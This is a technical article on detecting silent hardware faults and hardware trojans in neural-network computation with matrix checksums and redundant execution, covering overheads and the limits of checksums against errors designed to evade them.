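# Runtime integrity checking of neural network computation with checksums and redundant execution

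## Neural network computation, random faults and hardware trojans

Runtime integrity checking means testing whether a chip computes correctly while it runs or trains a neural network. Chips develop defects, and some defects change results without triggering an error message. Someone with access to a chip's design or manufacture could also build in a circuit that changes results on purpose. There are two basic ways to catch such errors. The first uses algebra. The rows and columns of a correct matrix product must satisfy certain relations, and a few extra sums show whether they do. The second is to repeat the work, on the same chip or another one, and compare the results. How well either method works depends on what the chip is calculating and on the source of the errors.

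### A transformer layer and a training step

Most large language models are transformers, which are networks made of many layers with the same structure. The model represents each token of text (a word or piece of a word) as a list of D numbers, with D around 8,000 in a large model. For T tokens, these lists form the rows of a T × D matrix X. Each layer transforms X in two stages.

The first stage, attention, lets each token draw on the others. The chip multiplies X by three matrices of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and gets Q = XW₁, K = XW₂ and V = XW₃. It then multiplies Q by the transpose of K, which yields one score for every pair of tokens. A nonlinear function, the softmax, turns each row of scores into positive fractions that add up to one. The chip multiplies those fractions by V and the result by a fourth weight matrix, W₄. (In practice it does the middle part in several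 narrower slices side by side.)

The second stage processes each token separately. The chip multiplies the input by W₅ and by W₆, passes one of the two results through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the output entry by entry with the other result. It then multiplies by W₇ to return to width D. Between the stages it rescales each row, which is called layer normalisation. The whole layer consists of nine matrix products, with some nonlinear operations in between that take little compute.

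A check that reads each number in a matrix multiplication only a few times can add very little arithmetic, because the multiplication uses each number in many operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that multiplying an N×P matrix by a P×M matrix takes about 2NPM operations. The two inputs hold only NP + PM numbers. With 4,096 tokens, D = 8,192 and a W₅ that is 32,768 columns wide, the product takes about 2.2 trillion operations. The inputs and output together hold about 436 million numbers, so the chip performs about five thousand operations for every number it reads or writes.

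*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites measurements in which matrix products take between 42.8% and 96.6% of execution time in language-model workloads. At the low end, more than half of execution time goes to work that a check on matrix products does not cover.

Using a finished model requires only this forward pass through the layers. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips), describes a training step on one GPU as a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update. The forward pass ends by computing the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions were. The backward pass computes the gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It too consists mostly of matrix products. If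 a layer computed Y = XW, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, then the gradient for the weights is XᵀG and the gradient passed back to the previous layer is GWᵀ. Each of these products takes as much arithmetic as the original, so training takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass alone.

The simplest way to train on many chips adds one more operation, an all-reduce. Every chip holds the same weights and processes its own share of the data. The all-reduce then sums the gradients over all chips and gives every chip the total, which it uses to update its weights. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* writes out this procedure line by line.

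If one chip contributes a wrong gradient to the all-reduce, every chip receives the same wrong total and makes the same wrong update, so the copies of the weights stay identical. Altenbernd and colleagues raise this as an objection to schemes that only compare checksums of the weights between copies.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Chips store most of these numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for scale. Because each result is rounded to fit the format, the order of addition can change the sum. For example, with three significant decimal digits, adding 1230 + 4 + 4 from left to right first gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. The chip has worked correctly both times, although neither result equals the exact sum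 of 1238.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme example. Its program added four numbers and their negatives, which sum to exactly zero, in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different answers.

Each entry of the large product above is a sum of 8,192 terms, which the software divides among the chip's processing units. Thinking Machines found that repeating the same product on the same GPU with the same data gives results that are identical to the last bit. But when the number of inputs that the chip processes together changes, the software may divide the sum differently, which can change the result. Training also commonly does most of its arithmetic in bfloat16, a two-byte format with only two to three decimal digits of precision, while keeping a more precise four-byte copy of the weights. So a check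 that compares two sums from different orders of addition cannot require them to be equal and has to allow a tolerance, the largest mismatch it accepts as ordinary rounding error.

### Silent data corruption

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible outcomes of a hardware fault, taken from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. The fault is benign if the output is still correct. A protection circuit may detect and repair the fault, or detect it but be unable to repair it. The fourth outcome is silent data corruption, in which the hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error.

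The best-known case comes from Facebook, now Meta, where files were going missing from a database. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers traced the loss to core 59 of a single processor. The core computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it correctly computed that of 1.1⁵² as 142. The program used the result as a file size, so it treated the file as empty and skipped it, and the machine's logs showed no errors.

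In a 2025 post on its engineering blog, Meta put the rate of silent data corruption at "about one fault per thousand devices", compared with a historical rate of one per million for soft errors, the stray bit flips that cosmic rays cause. Meta does not state what period the count covers or how it arrived at the figure, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. It is consistent with the earlier paper, in which Dixit and colleagues reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. If the rate carries over to a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, roughly the number Meta used to train Llama 3, about sixteen of them would be faulty.

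*LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults in training, lists latent silicon defects, ageing circuits, and overly aggressive voltage and frequency settings as causes of hardware faults. Some faults are permanent, some come and go, and some occur only once. Meta adds that they depend on the data, the temperature and the age of the device, so a chip may pass its tests for months and then begin to fail.

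Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, studied the wrong values that faulty hardware produces. They simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, permanently fixed one signal at a time to 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs, which took more than three million simulator hours. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a hang or a detected error. Of some 600 million corrupted values, 50.68% were zeros. Only 1.01% were infinities or "not a number" codes, which simple software screens look for. The other 48.31% were ordinary-looking wrong numbers, and fewer than 40% of those differed from the right value in a single bit.

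These are shares of corrupted values, not of faults. A control-logic fault often corrupts 20–75% of a whole processing block's output, so such faults weigh heavily in the totals, and they are the ones that mostly produce zeros. The simulation covers only permanent faults. Still, the results are evidence against the common practice of modelling a hardware error as one randomly flipped bit.

Many of the errors will do little harm. Tung and colleagues found that the exponent bits, which set a number's scale, flip least often. When Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped single bits while training a small model, only flips in exponent bits measurably changed its loss.

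### Why memory codes do not protect arithmetic

Data-centre chips already carry error-correcting codes for their memory, but these cannot catch a wrong product because they only detect changes to a word after it is written. When the chip writes a word to memory, a circuit calculates a few extra bits from that word and stores them next to it. When the chip reads the word back, the circuit repeats the calculation and compares the results. The usual version repairs one flipped bit and detects two. Dixit and colleagues cite a thousandfold drop in radiation errors in on-chip memory with this protection.

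But the code only guarantees that the word read from memory is the word that was written. Suppose a processor multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 5. The memory circuit receives the 5, calculates the extra bits for it, and detects no error on any later read. The chip also can't predict the product's extra bits from those of the 2 and the 3, because multiplication does not preserve codes of this kind. A check on arithmetic needs a relation that multiplication does preserve, and the row and column sums of a matrix provide one.

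The simulated GPU in the study by Tung and colleagues had error-correcting codes throughout its caches and memory. All 25,000 silent corruptions happened anyway.

### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden modification of a chip. Its trigger is the condition that activates it, such as a data pattern or a count of operations, and its payload is what it does once active. The payloads relevant here alter a computed value. The chip calculates correctly until the trigger occurs, so factory tests may miss a trojan with a rare trigger.

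Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, put a trojan into a commercial accelerator design and showed that the chip could run a sabotaged version of a neural network without any change to the model or the software outside the chip. Their laboratory experiment on a reprogrammable chip shows that the attack is feasible, but it is not evidence that anyone has used it outside a laboratory.

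Warnecke and colleagues write that a trojan could be inserted by the chip's designer, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, someone who intercepts the design files in transit, or the factory. One of them can often do it alone. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, a survey of how engineers look for such flaws, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) warn that vulnerabilities from before fabrication can still be undetected when the chip is deployed.

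### Three adversaries

A check that works against defects may be useless against sabotage, so each check has to face three adversaries of rising strength.

Random faults are the weakest adversary, though the term applies only loosely. A defect has no information about the computation or the check. It can alter any value that passes through the damaged circuit, and it may alter it the same way every time, as core 59 did, but nobody has chosen the error to exploit a gap in the check.

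A fixed trojan whose designer did not foresee the check is stronger than a random fault. Its circuit can read the data that passes through its part of the chip, count operations, and overwrite values there. The designer chose the payload only for its effect on the network, but it can still escape detection by chance, for instance if the change it makes is smaller than the check's tolerance.

The strongest trojan is one whose designer knew the check. The circuit has the same access to data as before, but its designer knows which relation the operator tests, any fixed constants in it, the tolerance, and any regular schedule. The payload can then change several values together so that the relation still holds. If the check runs on the same chip, the payload can change the check's result instead. The designer does not know a random number that the operator draws later and keeps where the chip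 cannot read it. Adding a new check after the chips leave the factory may not help much, since the trojan of Warnecke and colleagues received its payload only after deployment.

Whether comparing two chips reveals a flaw also depends on how many chips carry it. *SiliFuzz* (2021), a paper on finding faulty processors, separates electrical defects, which affect one or a few chips, from logic bugs, which are part of the design. A trojan in the design files resembles a logic bug in this respect. Two chips made from those files can return the same wrong answer for the same data, in which case comparing their outputs does not reveal the error.

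### Four measures of a check

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 chips carries out a billion calculation steps a day, 900 million of them matrix products. One chip is defective, in line with Meta's rate, and returns 1,000 wrong results a day, spread evenly over everything the fleet computes. The operator installs a check on the matrix products.

| Measure | Meaning | Value in this fleet | Result per day |
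|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Part of the whole computation whose errors the check could detect | 90% | 900 wrong results come under the check, 100 do not |
| Miss probability | Chance that the check accepts a wrong result | 1% | 9 of the 900 pass |
| False alarm rate | Share of correct results that the check flags as wrong | 1 in 10 million | About 90 false alarms |
| Overhead | Extra time, hardware or energy, as a share of the unchecked computation | 3% | The work of 30 more chips |

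Each day 109 wrong results go undetected, and 100 of them arise in the part of the computation that the check does not cover. A better check on the matrix products could catch at most the other nine.

The false alarm rate has to be very low. At one in 10,000, the operator would face 90,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. At one in 10 million, there would be 981 alarms a day, 891 of which would point to the same chip.

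Published figures seldom come in these units. *SDCs in the Wild*, by Zheng, Wang and colleagues, reports from the Chinese company ByteDance that standard test programs miss over 60% of defective GPUs, which is a share of chips, not of results. Meta reported in 2022 that about 70% of the faulty processors it detected were found by both of its testing programmes, 23% only by long tests during maintenance, and 7% only by short tests alongside live work. These figures exclude the unknown number of faulty processors that both programmes missed.

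The significance of the miss probability also depends on the source of the error. A defective chip that errs 900 times a day in checked work will almost certainly set off an alarm within the hour. A trojan that fires once has a 1% chance of escaping detection if its error resembles a random one. But if the check is fixed and public, the trojan's designer can look for an error among the 1% that the check accepts, and the check will always miss that error.

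## Checksums for matrix multiplication

The column sums of a matrix product AB equal the column sums of A multiplied by B, so they can be computed without computing AB. Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, built a check on this fact and named the technique algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT). At the time, a common way to tolerate a faulty processor was to run copies of it and take a vote, which they said needed at least two or three times as much extra hardware. ABFT adds far less overhead, but it works only for operations that preserve the sums, such as matrix multiplication, addition and transposition, so it can't check the softmax or the other nonlinear steps of a transformer.

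### Carrying the sums through the product

Let A and B be n × n matrices, C their product, and e a column of n ones. Then eᵀA is a row containing the sum of each column of A, and Be is a column containing the sum of each row of B. Huang and Abraham append eᵀA to A as an extra row and Be to B as an extra column, then multiply the two enlarged matrices in the usual way.

The result contains C with an extra column, A(Be), and an extra row, (eᵀA)B. Matrix multiplication is associative, so A(Be) equals (AB)e, the row sums of C, and (eᵀA)B equals the column sums of C. The chip therefore computes each sum in two ways. It multiplies one input matrix by the sums of the other, which gives the carried checksum, and it adds up the entries of C after the multiplication. If the two results differ by more than rounding can explain, an error has occurred.

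For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and the row sums of B are 11 and 15. Suppose a faulty chip computes the bottom-left entry of C = AB as 47 instead of 43.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Carried checksum | Actual sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | **47** | 50 | 93 | **97** |
| Carried checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 | |
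| Actual sum | **66** | 72 | | |

Row 2 and column 1 are both too large by 4. The wrong entry must be where they cross, and subtracting 4 from it restores 43. The method can also locate an error in a checksum. If the chip had computed the entries of C correctly but returned 90 instead of 93, row 2 would fail its check while both columns of C passed. The column of checksums would then add up to 131 instead of 134, which shows that the error is in the checksum.

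Row sums alone can also locate an error if the chip carries a second set of row sums that are weighted. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes the usual weighting, which multiplies the entries of a row by 1, 2, 3 and so on before adding them. The weighted sum of row 2 should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but the faulty chip gets 147. Dividing the weighted discrepancy of 4 by the plain discrepancy of 4 gives 1, so the error is in column 1.

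Both methods of correction assume a single wrong entry. An error pattern that leaves every sum intact needs at least two wrong entries in each row and column that it touches, and so at least four in all. In exact arithmetic, then, one, two or three wrong entries always show up, although only a single one is certain to be correctable. (Someone who knows the check can choose four errors that cancel.)

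Huang and Abraham assumed arrays in which each processor computes only one or a few entries of C, so a faulty processor corrupts few entries. A unit on a GPU computes many entries, and a control-logic fault like those Tung and colleagues simulated can corrupt a large share of them at once. When that many row and column checksums fail, their intersections no longer identify the wrong entries. *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025) presents a code that corrects some error patterns that earlier codes cannot. For most neural network work, it is simpler to detect the error and recompute the product, preferably on another chip, because a permanent defect may produce the same error again.

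### How much arithmetic the check adds

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. In the full scheme, summing A's columns and B's rows takes n² operations each, multiplying A's column sums by B and A by B's row sums takes 2n² each, and summing the rows and columns of C takes n² each. The total is 8n², or 4/n of the operations in the matrix multiplication itself.

Detecting an error without locating it takes less computation. The sparest method, a global checksum, compares the sum of all entries of C with the dot product of A's column sums and B's row sums. In the example, the dot product is 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, while the entries of the faulty C add up to 138, which reveals the error but not its position. An intermediate version checks only the row sums of C.

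| Check | Extra operations | Share at n = 128 | Share at n = 8,192 | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global checksum | 3n² | 1.2% | 0.018% | There is an error |
| Row checksums | 4n² | 1.6% | 0.024% | The row |
| Row and column checksums | 8n² | 3.1% | 0.049% | The entry, if only one is wrong |

A model's weights do not change during inference, so the operator can add up the rows of each weight matrix once and reuse the result for every request.

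### Checking during the product

The relation between the sums can also hold at every stage of a multiplication, if the chip builds up C in the right order. Bosilca, Delmas and colleagues (2008), in *Algorithmic Based Fault Tolerance Applied to High Performance Computing*, compute C as a running total. Step k multiplies column k of A by row k of B and adds the resulting n × n matrix to the total. In the example, the first step multiplies the column (1, 3) by the row (5, 6) and gives the rows (5, 6) and (15, 18). The carried checksums at that point are 1 × 11 = 11 and 3 × 11 = 33, which match the sums of those two rows.

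Bosilca and colleagues wanted a calculation to survive the loss of a process partway through. They used a 22 × 22 grid of 484 processors, 43 of which held only checksums. When one process died, the others reconstructed its data from the checksums and finished with a correct result, with less than 12% overhead.

For silent errors, checking during the multiplication lets the chip correct one wrong entry per step, instead of one in the whole product. But the chip has to keep both sets of checksums available throughout. *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports measured overheads of roughly 10% for a version that corrects errors this way, against close to 1% for one that only detects them.

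The detection-only version has to repeat the product after an error, so the better choice depends on how often errors happen. Wu and colleagues compared the two at an error rate of 1 in 256 for every tile (a small block of C). A large product has hundreds of tiles, so this rate strongly favours correction. In the hypothetical fleet of the previous section, one result in a million is wrong, and repeating those products would add about a millionth to the work. At similar rates, detection alone takes much less computation.

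### Why the operation count understates the cost

When a chip computes a checksum, fetching the numbers from memory takes longer than adding them. Kosaian and Rashmi (2021), in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, analyse this using arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory. Their test chip, NVIDIA's T4, can perform 65 trillion 16-bit operations and move 320 billion bytes per second, or about 203 operations per byte. A program with a lower arithmetic intensity than this is memory-bound, meaning the chip's arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data, and one with a higher intensity is compute-bound.

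Multiplying two n × n matrices of two-byte numbers takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes, so its intensity is n/3 operations per byte. That is 683 at n = 2,048, well into the compute-bound range, and about 11 at n = 32. Adding up the entries of a matrix takes one operation per two-byte number, so its intensity is one half at any size.

If the T4 multiplies two matrices with n = 8,192 and then rereads both inputs and the product to compute a global checksum, the extra arithmetic is 0.018%, as shown in the table above. But at the chip's rated speeds, the multiplication takes about 17 milliseconds and the extra reading takes about 1.3 milliseconds, a 7% overhead. At n = 2,048, the overhead calculated the same way is 30%.

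The overhead of a separate checksum pass grows as chips get faster at multiplication without getting equally faster at moving data. Zhai, Giem and colleagues (2021) give this overhead as a multiple of P/(nM) in *FT-BLAS*, which describes a fault-tolerant version of a standard linear algebra library. P is the speed of a matrix-matrix product, and M is the speed of a matrix-vector product, which is limited by memory. P was 5 to 20 times M on older Intel processors and up to 35 times M on those with wider arithmetic units. Earlier work reported an overhead of around 2% on an older processor, while Zhai and colleagues measured about 15% for the same approach on a newer one.

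They remedied this by fusing the check with the multiplication, adding each number to the relevant sums while it was already on the chip for the product. This removed most of the extra memory traffic and reduced the overhead to 2.9%. They measured this in double precision (64-bit numbers) on an Intel Skylake processor, with matrices from 2,048 to 10,240 on a side.

### Choosing a check by arithmetic intensity

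If a matrix product is memory-bound, extra arithmetic on numbers that the chip has already loaded can add almost no time. Kosaian and Rashmi use this in a thread-level check. A GPU divides a matrix product among many threads, each of which computes a small tile of C. For the check, each thread sums each row of its slice of B as it loads the slice, multiplies its slice of A by those sums, and compares the result with the row sums of its tile.

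Thread-level checksums take far more arithmetic than a global checksum because many threads compute the same sums, but they need no additional reads or writes to memory. The global checksum takes the least arithmetic, but a separate small program has to combine its partial sums from across the chip. Launching that program adds the most relative overhead when the matrix product is small.

Kosaian and Rashmi time every layer of a network with both the thread-level and global checks before deployment and keep the faster one. They tested square 16-bit matrix products from n = 32 to n = 2,048 on a T4 GPU, and the better check depended on arithmetic intensity, as expected. The thread-level check had up to 6.5 times less overhead when intensity was below the T4's compute-to-bandwidth ratio of 203, which corresponds to n of about 600, and the global check had up to 14 times less when intensity was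 above it. They also tried repeating each thread's multiplications, which added more than 70% overhead at the two largest sizes.

Choosing layer by layer reduced the total overhead from 17% to 4.6% on Coral, a small network for analysing video, and from 5.3% to 3.5% on Wide-ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier. These totals count only the layers that consist of matrix products.

They did not test language models, but the same reasoning applies to them. When a model generates text for a single user, it multiplies one row of numbers by each weight matrix. Each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 1 and the product is heavily memory-bound. When the model reads a prompt of several thousand tokens, or trains on that many, multiplying by the same weights is compute-bound. An operator would probably want a different check for each case.

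### Overheads measured on GPUs

Wu and colleagues fused checksums into a GPU program that multiplies matrices of 32-bit numbers. Like Kosaian and Rashmi, they found that the thread-level check adds a lot of overhead for large matrices. A thread has room for a tile of only about 8 × 8 entries, and computing the sums for a tile of width t adds 2/t to the arithmetic, or 25% when t is 8. The average overhead they measured on the T4 was also 25%. They got the best results by computing the sums over a block of up to 128 × 128 entries shared by many threads.

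| Source | Chip and precision | Matrices | Check | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Intel Skylake CPU, 64-bit | 2,048 to 10,240 | Separate pass | About 15% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Intel Skylake CPU, 64-bit | 2,048 to 10,240 | Fused, with correction | 2.9% |
| Kosaian and Rashmi | T4, 16-bit | Layers of Wide-ResNet-50 | Global | 5.3% |
| Kosaian and Rashmi | T4, 16-bit | Layers of Wide-ResNet-50 | Faster check for each layer | 3.5% |
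| Wu and colleagues | T4, 32-bit | Square, 1,024 to 6,144 | Fused, with correction | 14.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | A100, 32-bit | Square | Fused, with correction | 9.9% |

The figures for Wu and colleagues compare their program with and without the check, but their headline overhead of 8.89% compares the checked program with NVIDIA's library. On the T4, this comparison makes the check's overhead look smaller because their unchecked program was already faster than the library. On the A100, the unchecked program was slower than the library, and the checked program's overhead relative to the library was 15.3%.

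These 32-bit results do not carry over to most neural networks, which run at lower precision. Wu and colleagues' unchecked program reached about 4.7 trillion operations per second on the T4, while the chip's Tensor Cores, special units for low-precision matrix products, are rated at 65 trillion. A check that took the same time would add a much larger percentage to the running time of a product that finished 14 times sooner. The T4 and the A100 also date from 2018 and 2020, so the table is a better guide to what affects the overhead than to its exact size on a new accelerator. *FT-Transformer* (2025) addresses the low-precision case by arranging the checksums to suit Tensor Cores, and applies them to the products inside attention as well as to those with weight matrices.

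### Which random faults the sums reveal

With integers, the two versions of each sum agree exactly unless something has gone wrong, so the check detects any single wrong entry, however small the error. Some networks run on 8-bit integers and get this benefit. With floating-point numbers, the check detects an error only if it exceeds the tolerance.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured how well checksums catch errors in bfloat16 matrix products. He multiplied random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a T4, flipped bits in the products, and set the tolerance so that about one correct product in a million would raise an alarm. Row checksums caught 304 of 400 flips of a single exponent bit, 155 of 200 flips of a single sign bit, and none of 600 flips in the least significant digits. An earlier version of his test, which compared a single global sum, missed all 1,800 samples with flipped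 signs or digits. A global sum collects the rounding errors of almost 17 million entries, which hide a small error. Rexford and Jha (1992), in *Algorithm-based fault tolerance for floating-point operations in massively parallel systems*, had already found that checksums over whole matrices scale poorly in floating point, and proposed separate sums for parts of the matrix.

Khosla's settings allow a rough estimate of what the row check can detect. His matrices have entries spread evenly between −1 and 1, so a typical entry of the product is about 21 in size, and the tolerance for a row is about 13. If a fault replaces one entry with zero, the check will detect it only about half the time. If a fault replaces half a row with zeros, the sum will typically change by several hundred or more, and the check will almost certainly detect it. Control-logic faults tend to produce errors of this second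 kind, which is encouraging. The errors the check misses are small, and Altenbernd and colleagues found that flips outside the exponent had no measurable effect on training. A more serious weakness is that the check misses a quarter of the exponent flips.

Checksums have performed less well on defective machines. Khosla cites a 2025 study in which Ma and colleagues ran a checksum test in 32-bit precision on fifteen production machines known to be unhealthy. The test failed to flag silent corruption on fourteen of them. Ma and colleagues attribute this to errors so small, relative to the matrices, that they fell within the range of ordinary rounding. The sample was small, and the tolerance came from a worst-case formula, so a tighter tolerance might have caught more. Still, these defects were real, whereas Khosla and most of the other authors injected errors of their own choosing. A fleet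 that passes its checksums may therefore still contain faulty chips.

Hardware protection can cover faults that checksum designs often leave out. Kosaian and Rashmi, for instance, assume that only one output value is wrong and that the control logic is already protected. *RedMulE-FT* (Wiese, Tortorella and Item, 2025) adds duplicate circuits and error-detecting codes to a small matrix engine. Protecting only the data path required 2.3% more chip area and cut uncorrected faults by a factor of 11. Protecting the control signals as well raised the extra area to 25.2%, and a million simulated faults then caused no functional errors. Checksums, however, need no new circuits, so an operator can add them to chips already in use.

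## Why a known checksum does not stop a deliberate error

A random fault rarely leaves every row and column sum of a matrix product intact, so checksums catch most large faults. Someone who knows the sums can choose an error that leaves all of them intact. The argument goes like this:

1. The check is a fixed set of linear equations that the entries of a correct product satisfy.
2. The adversary knows the equations.
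3. The adversary can change several entries of the product together.
4. There are fewer equations than entries, so some changes satisfy every equation.

If all of this holds, the chip can return a wrong product that passes the check. The algebra is sound, and the usual equations have been public since Huang and Abraham's 1984 paper. It is less obvious that a small hidden circuit can coordinate its changes, or that such restricted changes do any harm. An operator might also hope to catch these errors with more checksums, or with secret ones.

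### The errors that pass

Let C be the correct n × n product, C′ the product that the chip returns, and E = C′ − C the error. If the carried checksums are right, C′ passes exactly when every row and every column of E sums to zero. This condition does not depend on the input matrices A and B, so an error that passes for one pair of inputs passes for all of them. The adversary can therefore choose the error in advance, without knowing the data.

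An adversary can construct such an error by filling the top-left (n − 1) × (n − 1) block of E with any numbers, then setting the last entry of each of those rows and columns so that every such row and column sums to zero. Setting the bottom-right corner to the sum of the block makes both the last row and the last column sum to zero. The adversary chooses (n − 1)² entries freely, so the undetected errors form a space of dimension (n − 1)².

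Counting equations gives the same answer. The n row sums and n column sums give 2n equations, but both sets add up to the same total, so only 2n − 1 are independent. At n = 4,096, the checksums impose 8,191 independent constraints on 16,777,216 entries. The adversary can still choose from a 16,769,025-dimensional space of errors that the checksums miss, which keeps 99.95% of the original dimensions.

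The smallest of these errors changes four entries at the corners of a rectangle in the matrix, adding a number d at two opposite corners and subtracting d at the other two. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes this pattern as a blind spot of any unweighted row and column checksum. A matrix with n = 4,096 contains about 70 trillion such rectangles. A defect that wrote four unrelated wrong values would almost never produce the pattern, but someone can choose it deliberately, and the check will miss it every time. In floating point, the changes may not cancel exactly because the chip rounds the entries when it stores them, but the check has to tolerate small mismatches anyway.

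### A wrong product with the right sums

*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives a small example. Let A have rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (1, −6) and (1, 6). The correct product AB has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). Suppose the chip swaps the product's two columns.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Carried checksum | Actual sum |
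|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **6** | **5** | 11 | 11 |
| Row 2 | **6** | **7** | 13 | 13 |
| Carried checksum | 12 | 12 | 24 | |
| Actual sum | 12 | 12 | | |

All four entries are wrong, but every row and column sum is still correct. The error has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which is the rectangle pattern with d = 1. For a 2 × 2 matrix, every undetected error is a multiple of this one.

The exchange passes the column check only because both columns of the correct product happen to add up to 12. Exchanging two columns swaps their sums but always preserves the row sums, so an operator who checks only row sums, as in Khosla's tests, would miss the exchange of any two columns. Ji and colleagues note that accidental faults in the circuits that select memory addresses also commonly exchange rows or columns.

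### Coordinating several changes

The sums would reveal a hidden modification to one multiplier if it corrupted only one entry, but this is not much of an obstacle for an adversary on a GPU, where many entries pass through the same unit. Changes that cancel in the sums of one block of the matrix also cancel in the sums of the whole matrix, and a block of 128 × 128 entries, like those in the GPU program by Wu, Zhai and colleagues, has 127² = 16,129 dimensions of undetected error. Corrupting many entries is still easier than making the changes cancel. Control-logic faults, for instance, corrupt many entries at once but usually change the sums.

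A better objection is that balanced changes presumably need more added circuitry than crude ones, and a larger modification is easier to find. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) rely on this reasoning in *TPAD*, a design for chips that check themselves for trojans, and expect inspection after manufacture to expose the more elaborate attacks. But inspection has limits. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) discusses a published trojan that changes only the chemical doping of a few transistors and leaves the chip's layout as it was. That trojan only held some stored values constant, so it does not show that a modification this small could balance its errors.

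The nearest evidence is *FINN-Tro* (2026), which describes a test trojan in a small image-recognition accelerator. One of its payloads swaps output scores, and the trojan reduced accuracy as intended with modest extra hardware. Swapping two scores in the same row preserves the row's sum, so an error that passes a row check looks practical. It is not known whether a small circuit could also preserve the column sums. *FINN-Tro* leaves evaluating verification checkers to future work, and nobody seems to have tested a matrix checksum against a trojan whose errors preserve the sums being checked.

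### Whether balanced errors do damage

The requirement that the changes in each row add up to zero does not restrict what the adversary can achieve when the product feeds a softmax. Examples are the product that computes the attention scores and the final product of a language model, which gives every possible next token a score that a softmax turns into a probability.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the adversary wants the second to win. Adding 3 to its score gives 5, 6 and 1, which raises the sum from 9 to 12, so the row check fails. Subtracting 1 from every score then gives 4, 5 and 0, which brings the sum back to 9, so the check passes. The subtraction does not change the softmax probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. An error with a zero row sum can therefore change these probabilities in any way that an unrestricted error can.

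Elsewhere in the network, the checksum only weakly restricts a deliberate error. In a row of 8,192 numbers, keeping the row sum unchanged still leaves 8,191 independent directions of change.

Column sums are harder for the adversary to preserve. Each row belongs to one token, so an adversary who changes one token's numbers must make an opposite change to other tokens' numbers. A prompt of several thousand tokens has plenty of rows where the adversary can do this, though the side effects might be noticed.

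When the model generates text for a single user, the product has only one row. Row and column sums together leave (m − 1)(n − 1) dimensions of undetected error in an m × n product. This is zero for m = 1, because the column sums detect every error. But the column sums of a one-row matrix are the row itself, so checking them means repeating the whole multiplication. An operator who wants a check that takes less computation has only the row sum, and the adversary can swap any two scores without changing it.

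Nobody seems to have tested whether a trojan could use balanced errors to steer a large language model towards a particular behaviour while the checksums are running, so this remains unproven.

### More sums and fixed weights

Also checking row sums weighted by 1, 2, 3 and so on catches the rectangle, because adding d in one column and subtracting it in another changes the weighted sum. But the adversary can instead make three changes, +1, −2 and +1, in neighbouring columns. The plain sum changes by 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. In columns 1 to 3, the weighted sum changes by 1 − 4 + 3 = 0, and the same holds for any three neighbouring columns. Repeating the pattern in three neighbouring rows, multiplied by 1, −2 and 1 respectively, gives nine changes that leave every plain and weighted row and column sum unchanged. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* likewise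 constructs a pattern that defeats exact correction by a code with two weighted sums.

| Check at n = 4,096 | Independent equations | Dimensions of undetected error | Smallest undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global checksum | 1 | 16,777,215 | 2 entries anywhere |
| Row sums | 4,096 | 16,773,120 | 2 entries in one row |
| Row and column sums | 8,191 | 16,769,025 | 4 entries |
| Row and column sums, plain and weighted | 16,380 | 16,760,836 | 9 entries |

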